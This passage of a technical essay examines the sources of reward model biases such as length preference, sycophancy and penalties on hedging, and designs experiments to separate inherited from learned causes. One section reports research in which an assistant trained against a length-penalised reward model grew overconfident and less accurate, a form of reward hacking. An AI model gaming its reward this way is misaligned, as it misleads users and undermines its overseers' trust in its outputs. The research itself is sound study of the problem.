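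Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if this kind of edit mostly corrects it. Length bias, a bias against expressions of uncertainty, and a preference for certain answer positions all qualify. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and the edit reduced that drop.

Two other biases were harder to correct this way: sycophancy and sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. All five reward models sometimes scored a wrong answer highest because the user had suggested it, even on questions they otherwise got right. An edit that reduced this sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. To measure sensitivity to style, the study calculated how probable an answer was under each of ten language models compared with the others. The average absolute correlation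 between these values and the reward scores was about 0.1, but it was 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

Complexity in this sense doesn't reveal a bias's origin. An inherited cue could lie along one direction or be spread over many, and so could one learned from the labels. Comparing the models with each other says more about origin, because two of the five share a training pipeline and size but not a backbone, and another pair shares a backbone but not a pipeline:

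| Backbone and training pipeline | Agrees with a wrong user | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork | 31% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B, Skywork | 24% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Allen AI | 58% | 0.27 |

For the last column, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and checked whether the model scored high confidence best when it also picked the right answer. Changing the pipeline changed the sycophancy rate by 27 points, while changing the backbone changed it by 7. The backbone made the larger difference for confidence, so a single conclusion about where "reward model biases" come from would be wrong for at least one of the two. The comparison is rough because a pipeline includes more than its preference data, and each sycophancy rate covers only the questions that model could answer.

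Editing out the confidence directions removed a bias from the Qwen model, raising its correlation to 0.39, but removed useful information from the Skywork Llama model, lowering its correlation to 0.13.

### When newer models penalise long answers

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did not all treat length the same way, so they cannot all have inherited the same length preference unchanged from pretraining. The one that rewarded verbosity is built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that does not generate text. The newer ones that penalised long answers are built on Llama and Qwen. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers curating the newer training data against verbosity.

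If so, the direction of the length bias comes largely from the data. This is consistent with a backbone in which length is salient but not tied to a preference. The backbone could still have had a leaning towards long answers that the curated data outweighed. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the old and new models differ in architecture, size and training data.

The newer models may not penalise length in general, either. The Skywork Llama model's scores correlated positively with length (0.27) across the answers in RewardBench 2, although differences between prompts could explain some of that. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the verbose maths solutions by padding correct ones, and padded text may read worse for reasons other than its length. A reward model could penalise padding in a maths solution and still favour long answers to open questions.

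### Where the pressure goes after a repair

Suppressing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against the Skywork Llama reward model, after subtracting a length penalty from the score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

They compared $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each. As the penalty grew, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the assistant's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from before training, so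 reinforcement learning alone did not cause these shifts.

The assistant found another way to earn reward from the same scores. This resembles the prediction that training will move to the next easiest cue, but that prediction is about how a reward model learns, and here the reward model never changed. The penalty may have encouraged the assistant to hedge less. Hedging takes words, so at $\lambda = 8$ a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, and the reward models already gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty.

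Testing the prediction itself requires retraining the reward model without the cue. In the two-cue example, the result depends on how the cues are related in the data. If length and correctness vary independently, balancing length leaves the influence of correctness at 1.39, so nothing replaces length. If they always agree, deleting the length direction before training shifts the whole preference to correctness, which previously had a ninth of length's influence.

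The networks that Shah and colleagues trained learned to use a substitute for the missing cue, but the WebGPT reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on balanced pairs apparently did not. Even where a substitute exists, it's hard to predict which cue it will be. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, which suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy. In the team's reinforcement-learning runs, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

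They also found that a repair can look successful only because of how it is measured. One published method fits a curve to scores against lengths and subtracts it from the scores. In five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models all ended up with a negative correlation, and in three of them it was stronger than the original. Using this repair to test where the shortcut came from would have given different answers depending on the correlation used.

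Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a clean repair cannot be distinguished from one that shifts the problem elsewhere or overcorrects by scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof uses cases that match on the fixed set and differ only in the assistant that reinforcement learning starts from. Telling the repairs apart requires looking at the answers an assistant produces after optimising against the repaired score, and at several biases at once. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported all of this.

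### Limiting how far the backbone moves

Another kind of intervention restricts what fine-tuning can do to the backbone. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from an earlier finding that a randomly initialised head can damage pretrained features. For a linear head, the gradient that reaches the chosen answer's hidden state is

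$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\text{chosen}}} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,w$$

so the first updates push the backbone along $w$, which is still random. The backbone adapts to an arbitrary direction before the head has learned anything.

Their remedy is to keep the original output layer next to the new reward head, so that both read the same hidden states, and to train on two losses together:

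$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the output layer gives to the chosen answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The second loss keeps the hidden states useful for writing text. Its weight $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default and 0.001 when the reward head is linear.

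Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with training only a nonlinear head on a frozen backbone. All the models in the table started from an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. The training data and the first test set came from Unified Feedback, and the other two test sets used unfamiliar prompts and answers.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
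|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Regularised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

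With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the frozen backbone on unfamiliar data from HHH-Alignment and equally well on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues see evidence in these results that fine-tuning damages the representation, but only the HHH-Alignment result supports this. With more data, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the frozen backbone on every test. The frozen model gained less than two points on Unified Feedback from fifty times as much data, so it was probably limited by what its head could extract from the backbone. Much of what a reward model learns from preference training seems to require changing the representation.

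The regularised models did best throughout, partly because the extra loss preserves the backbone and partly because it trains the model to write the chosen answers, which gives it a second way to learn from the preference data. As a control, Yang and colleagues applied the text-writing loss to ordinary pretraining text instead. With 40,000 pairs, the HHH-Alignment score rose from 70.3 to 74.5 with pretraining text and to 78.7 with the chosen answers, so about half of the gain depended on the chosen answers. With 400,000 pairs, the two versions scored about the same.

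All these figures are accuracies, and none of the tests separates long answers from short ones. Measuring length reliance in the same three kinds of model would give more direct evidence of its source. If length reliance were already strong with a frozen backbone, fine-tuning would not have needed to build a representation of length, though the head could still have learned from the labels to use it. If length reliance appeared only when the backbone could change, the altered representation would be the more likely cause.

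Regularisation is harder to interpret because it protects the backbone's existing features. It may keep features that help a reward model recognise good answers, but also inherited leanings, which may explain the lasting gap between the regularised Llama and Gemma models that Christian and colleagues examined. If regularisation reduced reliance on length, this would suggest that ordinary fine-tuning had helped create that reliance, provided the reduction also appeared when the regularisation used pretraining text instead of the chosen answers.

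## Designing an experiment that separates the sources

Published studies have mostly varied either the backbone, as Christian and colleagues did, or the balance of the labels, as Singhal and colleagues did for answer length. Training each backbone on each label balance can separate a bias already present in the backbone from the weight on length that the reward model learns from the labels. Adding a cue that is harder to detect than length shows how much of that learned weight depends on length being easy to use.

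### Two cues and four training sets

The two cues should predict the labels equally well but differ in how easily they can be extracted from a backbone. Hermann and colleagues could build such features into artificial data, but an experimenter working with text has to find suitable cues. Length is a natural choice for the easy cue, but correctness is a poor choice for the hard one because changing how often correct answers win also changes what counts as a good answer.

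An arbitrary property that takes some knowledge to notice would work better. Suppose every prompt asks for two historical examples. An answer can give them in chronological order or in reverse, and swapping them changes neither its length nor its content. A language model can detect the order only if it knows roughly when the events happened. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter should measure the codelengths of both cues on every backbone to confirm that order is harder to extract. A general claim would need more than one pair of cues, because *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), the RoBERTa study by Warstadt and colleagues, found that models' preferences varied considerably between pairs.

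For each prompt, the experimenter needs a better answer and a worse one, each in four versions: short or long, with the examples in order or reversed. Each training pair sets a long version against a short one and an ordered version against a reversed one. A random draw decides which version the better answer gets, and the better answer is always the chosen one. Changing the odds of the draw produces four training sets:

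| Training set | Longer answer wins | Chronological answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Length-skewed | 70% | 50% |
| Order-skewed | 50% | 70% |
| Tied | 70% | 70%, always the same answer as the longer one |

All four sets contain the same prompts, the same underlying answers, and the same numbers of long and short texts. The labels in the tied set cannot distinguish the cues, so that set is the most sensitive to differences in salience.

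An experimenter using an existing dataset can balance it by dropping pairs, but should then drop the same number at random from the skewed set to keep the two sets the same size. Reweighting keeps every pair, but a few unusual pairs can dominate training unless the experimenter caps the weights. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on debiasing reward models by reweighting their training data, includes a version that reweights 74,508 pairs by length alone. Its weights were proportional to the length difference, so they became very large for pairs with extreme differences.

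### Test pairs that differ in one cue

The test set needs equally good answers that differ only in length, and others that differ only in the order of the examples. The measure for length is the excess preference for the longer answer:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(r_{\text{long},i} - r_{\text{short},i}\big) - \frac{1}{2}$$

It is 0 for a neutral model and 0.10 for one that gives the longer answer an average win probability of 60%. Unlike a win rate, it reflects the size of the score gap.

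Asking a language model to lengthen an answer also changes other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *RATE* using film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one so that it no longer began with a vowel. In one example, GPT-4o also corrected the typos and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the reward model appeared to penalize opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, correctly shows that the opening vowel makes no difference.

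RATE compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. In several high-scoring reward models, its estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from comparing long and short answers in existing datasets. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of the dataset comparisons. They paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

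Their proof assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the score independently of the cue. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since lengthening a response tends to add details and shortening it tends to drop them. Human raters should therefore compare the two versions without knowing the purpose of the experiment, and the experimenter should keep only the pairs that the raters judge equally good. The rewriting model should not belong to the same family as any of the backbones, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family.

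### Runs, sample sizes and stopping points

The number of training runs usually limits such an experiment more than the number of test pairs does. If the probability for the longer answer varies between test pairs with a standard deviation of 0.25, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.008. Variation between runs is harder to reduce. Suppose that repeating a run with another seed changes $E$ with a standard deviation of 0.03. Comparing the effect of the data in two backbones involves four averages, so with $n$ seeds each its standard error is

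$$0.03\sqrt{4/n} = 0.06/\sqrt{n}$$

A difference of 0.08 between the backbones would be 1.3 standard errors with one seed but 3 standard errors with five seeds. Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds, which makes their runs reproducible, but they did not measure how much results vary between seeds. Hermann and colleagues averaged over ten runs and tested each model on 900 items, split evenly across every combination of their two features.

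Six backbones, four training sets and five seeds make 120 runs. That is far fewer than the 3,471 fine-tuning runs in *Learning Which Features Matter*, although those runs used RoBERTa, which is much smaller than current backbones.

The experimenter should fix the stopping points in advance. In the Skywork runs of Christian and colleagues, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed for about 4,000 steps, or 64,000 pairs, so an experimenter who stopped sooner could mistake a temporary difference for a lasting one. The backbones also settled at different speeds. At step 4,000 of 9,578, the rank correlation between a model's token scores at that step and its final scores was about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma and Qwen.

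One reasonable plan is to train each reward model on a single pass over 64,000 pairs and measure it after 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, because with a decaying rate an early checkpoint differs from a model trained on only that many pairs. Some backbones may learn faster in general, so the experimenter should also compare them at equal accuracy on pairs whose two responses are the same length.

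Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy would bias the result. Validation pairs from the skewed set favour long answers too, so this rule would tend to pick checkpoints that rely on length.

### Learning rate and training method

The learning rate can determine whether pretraining appears to matter. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could count a and add one. Models that had been trained to count b often enough during pretraining learned to count it properly even when this shortcut usually worked. Models that had rarely been trained to count b learned to do so only if the shortcut sometimes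 failed and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested, which were a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. An experimenter who tried only the lower rate could have concluded that pretraining fixes the outcome.

The main grid should use one learning rate for all backbones, and a second should use a rate tuned for each one. Tuning should maximise accuracy on pairs of equal length, where relying on length cannot help.

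The main grid should also use one training method throughout, while a smaller grid can compare head-only training, LoRA and full fine-tuning on two or three backbones. The experiment should match the starting scale of the new head across backbones as well, since the theory of Anguita and colleagues implies that this scale affects how much a reward model inherits. Hidden states differ in size between backbones, so identical random heads can produce more widely spread scores on one backbone than on another. Rescaling each head until the starting scores have the same spread removes that difference.

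### A worked decomposition

Here are invented values of the excess preference for the longer answer, averaged over seeds, for two backbones:

| Backbone | Balanced data | Length-skewed data | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The data effect is the average slope, 0.16. The backbone effect is the difference between A's average of 0.20 and B's average of 0.08, which is 0.12. The interaction is the difference between the slopes, 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08.

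The backbone effect mixes two things. If $d$ is a backbone's value on balanced data and $s$ is its slope, then

$$\text{backbone effect} = (d_A - d_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_A - s_B) = 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12$$

Interpreting the two terms separately is more informative. The balanced labels favor neither length, so the difference of 0.08 on balanced data suggests that A has a stronger disposition towards long answers. The difference in slopes suggests that length is more salient in A, because the same skew in the labels produced more reliance on length.

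The gap between A and B on balanced data could also arise without any disposition, if the longer test answers are slightly better and A is better at recognising quality. In that case, the gap should shrink when the experimenter keeps only the pairs on which raters were most evenly divided. A randomly initialised head can also start out favouring or penalising length, but this effect should average out over seeds. The 0.06 that the backbones share on balanced data could come from a shared disposition or from a flaw in the test pairs, and comparing A with B can't distinguish the two.

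A's steeper slope might only mean that A learns everything faster at this learning rate or spreads its scores more widely. If so, A should also prefer better answers over worse ones of the same length more strongly than B does. A's slope is also steeper in log-odds, at about 0.98 compared with about 0.50 for B, but in other cases which slope is steeper will sometimes depend on the scale.

These numbers also show whether each model relies on length more than the labels justify. A neutral model that had fully learned the 70% skew would give the longer of two equally good answers a probability of 0.70, an excess of 0.20. On skewed data, A is 0.10 above that level and B is 0.06 below it. A's slope is 0.20, so the extra 0.10 was already present on balanced data.

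### What the harder cue adds

Even if both backbones had a slope of 0.16, the cause would be unclear. The skew might produce that much reliance on any cue, or only on a cue as easy to use as length. Both explanations predict the same result if length is the only cue in the experiment.

A codelength measured before fine-tuning, on texts split evenly between the two values of the cue, excludes the label correlation that the experimenter is trying to separate out. Measuring how fast the model learns length from the skewed pairs doesn't help, because that measure includes the correlation. When Lim and colleagues measured how available a shortcut is to a network during training, availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the correct label.

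Suppose that chronological order, with the same 70% skew, has a slope of 0.03 in both backbones. The two cues correlate equally with the labels, so label correlation cannot explain why the slope for order is smaller than the slope for length. The gap is 0.17 in A and 0.09 in B, and the average, 0.13, measures the advantage of the easier cue. The extra 0.08 in A is the interaction again. The 0.09 that both backbones share could come from length being simple in the text, or from both backbones representing length more clearly than order.

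The labels would justify a slope of 0.20 for either cue, so the slope of 0.03 for order reflects only what the model has learned so far. If that slope rises towards 0.20 at the later stopping points, the easier cue's advantage was mostly that the model learned it sooner. If it levels off at 0.03, more training of the same kind is unlikely to remove the advantage.

### Making the harder cue salient without giving it a value

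The decisive experiment would make chronological order easy to decode from a backbone's representations without making the backbone favour it, then repeat the same preference fine-tuning. Order would remain just as complicated in the text, so any change in how much the reward model relies on it would have to come from the altered representation.

The further pretraining could use texts that each give two historical examples. Half of the texts would give the examples in chronological order and half in reverse order, with good and bad writing equally common in both halves. A neutral marker word would follow each text, such as "blue" for chronological order and "green" for reverse order, with the meanings swapped in half of the runs. Predicting this word trains the backbone to encode the order in its hidden state at the end of the text, where the reward head will read it. The training loss should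 count only the marker word, so that the backbone is not trained to write either kind of text.

A second copy of each backbone should be trained on the same texts for the same number of steps, but with randomly assigned markers, so that it learns nothing about order from them. Without this copy, an experimenter could not tell whether a change in the reward model was just a side effect of further training.

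Before preference fine-tuning, the experimenter needs to check that order has a much shorter codelength in the treated copy than in the control copy, while length has about the same codelength in both. The relative probability that each copy gives to ordered and reversed versions of the same answer should also be unchanged. If the treated copy now favours chronological answers, the training has added a disposition as well as salience. The reward model's excess preference for order on balanced data is a further check, since salience alone should not change it.

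If the slope for order then rises from 0.03 to 0.12 in the treated copy but stays at 0.03 in the control copy, the change in representation would have increased reliance on order. That would mean a cue's simplicity depends on what the backbone has already learned. In the tied set, reliance should also shift from length to order. If the slope stays at 0.03 in both copies, ease of use has another source, such as how simple the cue is in the text or how the architecture processes it.

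A null result is convincing only if the manipulation was strong. *Learning Which Features Matter* found that RoBERTa could represent linguistic features after relatively little pretraining but began to prefer them to surface features only after more than a billion words. The further pretraining should therefore bring the codelength for order close to the codelength for length. Repeating the probe during fine-tuning would also help check whether the new representation fades before the reward head learns to use it.

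No published study seems to have tried this manipulation on reward models, although Lovering and colleagues suggested a similar intermediate task in 2021. The nearest precedent is the letter-counting experiment of Jain and colleagues, in which reliance on the cue did depend on pretraining. But their models had already been trained on the counting task used in fine-tuning, so pretraining taught them the task as well as making the cue readable. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares reward models with and without an extra pretraining stage, under otherwise identical settings, and reports that the stage improved performance. However, that stage trains a model to distinguish the outputs of different policies, which is already close to scoring answers, and the comparison does not isolate the salience of a single cue.

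### Starting from random weights

Training a randomly initialized copy of the model on the same four sets shows what the labels and architecture can produce without pretraining. If this copy also has a steep slope for length, inherited salience is not necessary to produce a steep slope, although it may still contribute to the slope in the pretrained model.

This control works only if the untrained network can learn the task. The network has no information about when historical events happened, so a slope of zero for order would not be evidence about simplicity bias. *Learning Which Features Matter* included nine control tasks alongside its 20 ambiguous ones. A similar control here would be a training set in which only the hard cue predicts the winner. The experimenter should compare cues in the untrained network only if it learns that set, and should state this rule before training. Discarding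 failed runs, as Cruz and colleagues did, can alter a result if the rule is set afterwards. A simpler hard cue that doesn't depend on world knowledge would make this control more useful.

Pretraining may also replace one shortcut with another. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared image classifiers trained on bird photographs, either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Pretraining reduced their dependence on yellow objects in the background but made them depend on human faces. A random network that relies less on length could therefore still rely on another shortcut, which a test for length alone would miss.

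### How the experiment can go wrong

If length is confounded with content, the apparent length effect will depend on how the answers became longer. The experimenter can lengthen one set of answers by adding relevant details and another by wording the same points less concisely. A preference for length itself should appear in both sets. If longer answers score higher only when they add details, the reward model is probably responding to information. A difference between the RATE estimate and a simple comparison of long and short answers is another warning sign of confounding.

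Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which can create a false difference between backbones. One symptom is a gap that changes size when the experimenter measures length in words instead of tokens. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models, handles this by fitting

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{len}}$$

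where $P$ is the probability that the model prefers a given answer, $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ is the difference in tokens under that model's own tokenizer, and $\beta_0$ gives the preference at equal length. On a test of utilitarian judgements, all the models preferred the longer candidate, with $\beta_1$ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token, yet accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of the raw accuracy. So even a clear length preference may explain little of another result. Truncation is a related trap. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, as in the runs of Christian and colleagues, a long answer might fit under one tokenizer and lose its ending under another.

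Most backbones have already been instruction-tuned, possibly on preference data with its own length skew. An experimenter who starts only from these versions could mistake the effects of that tuning for effects of pretraining. Adding the purely pretrained version of each backbone to the grid lets the experimenter separate the two. If A's excess of 0.10 on balanced data falls to 0.02 when fine-tuning starts from the purely pretrained version, instruction tuning produced most of the excess.

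Because $E$ cannot exceed 0.50, a cue near that ceiling can reverse the conclusion about salience. Suppose A had scored 0.45 on balanced data and 0.49 on skewed data. Its slope of 0.04, against 0.12 for B, would suggest that length is less salient in A, but in log-odds A's slope would be about 1.65 and B's about 0.50. Values close to 0.50, or slopes that change order between the two scales, are signs of this ceiling effect. A weaker skew brings the values back into a usable range. The hard cue can have the opposite problem, because a slope of 0.03 in both backbones may only mean that neither has started to learn it. Raising its skew to 90% should then produce a clear slope, and if it does not, the cue is too hard to be useful.

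With too few backbones, the results may be precise but apply only to those models. Extra seeds narrow the uncertainty about A and B, but two backbones can't establish that codelength predicts slope, because they differ in many other ways. The experimenter can drop one backbone at a time and see whether the conclusion changes, as it did when Christian and colleagues added Qwen. Public models with the same architecture but different pretraining seeds would provide more backbones with fewer differences between them, though these backbones might differ too little in salience to be informative.

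### A cheaper audit of a finished reward model

Someone who has only a finished reward model and its backbone can start by measuring the excess preference for length, using scores on about 500 pairs of double rewrites. If the training pairs are public, the next step is to count how often the longer answer won. A rate of 60% would justify an excess of at most about 0.10 if length were unrelated to quality in those pairs, and less if the longer answers were also better.

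The backbone's own leaning is harder to measure, because raw probabilities favour short texts. In a study of writing style, Fein and colleagues divided each answer's log-probability by its length in bytes, which also makes models with different tokenizers comparable. They then subtracted the median of this value across a panel of other language models. The same measure could be applied to the long and short rewrites. The subtraction matters because later text is often easier to predict from what came before, so even the average per byte can favour long answers. However, the result shows only whether this backbone leans towards long answers more than other models do, so it would miss a leaning they all share.

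A probe on the frozen backbone gives the codelengths for length and for a competing cue such as correctness. Together, these measurements suggest where to look:

| Excess preference for length | Backbone | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|
| No more than the labels justify | No unusual leaning | Correlation in the labels |
| More than the labels justify | Leans the same way | Disposition |
| More than the labels justify | No unusual leaning, but length is much easier to extract than the competing cue | Ease of use, whether inherited or not |

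If another reward model was trained with the same pipeline on a different backbone, as with the Skywork models on Llama and Qwen, scoring the same rewrites with both models gives a rough comparison of the backbones without any training.

The controlled experiment that needs the least compute freezes the backbone. The experimenter runs the backbone once over all the versions of the training answers and stores the last hidden states. For 64,000 pairs and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, one training set takes about 1 GB at 16-bit precision. Each reward model is then a logistic regression on stored vectors, so an ordinary computer can fit models to the balanced and skewed sets many times, for several backbones. If these models show much less excess preference for length than the finished reward model, the next step is to test LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same pairs.
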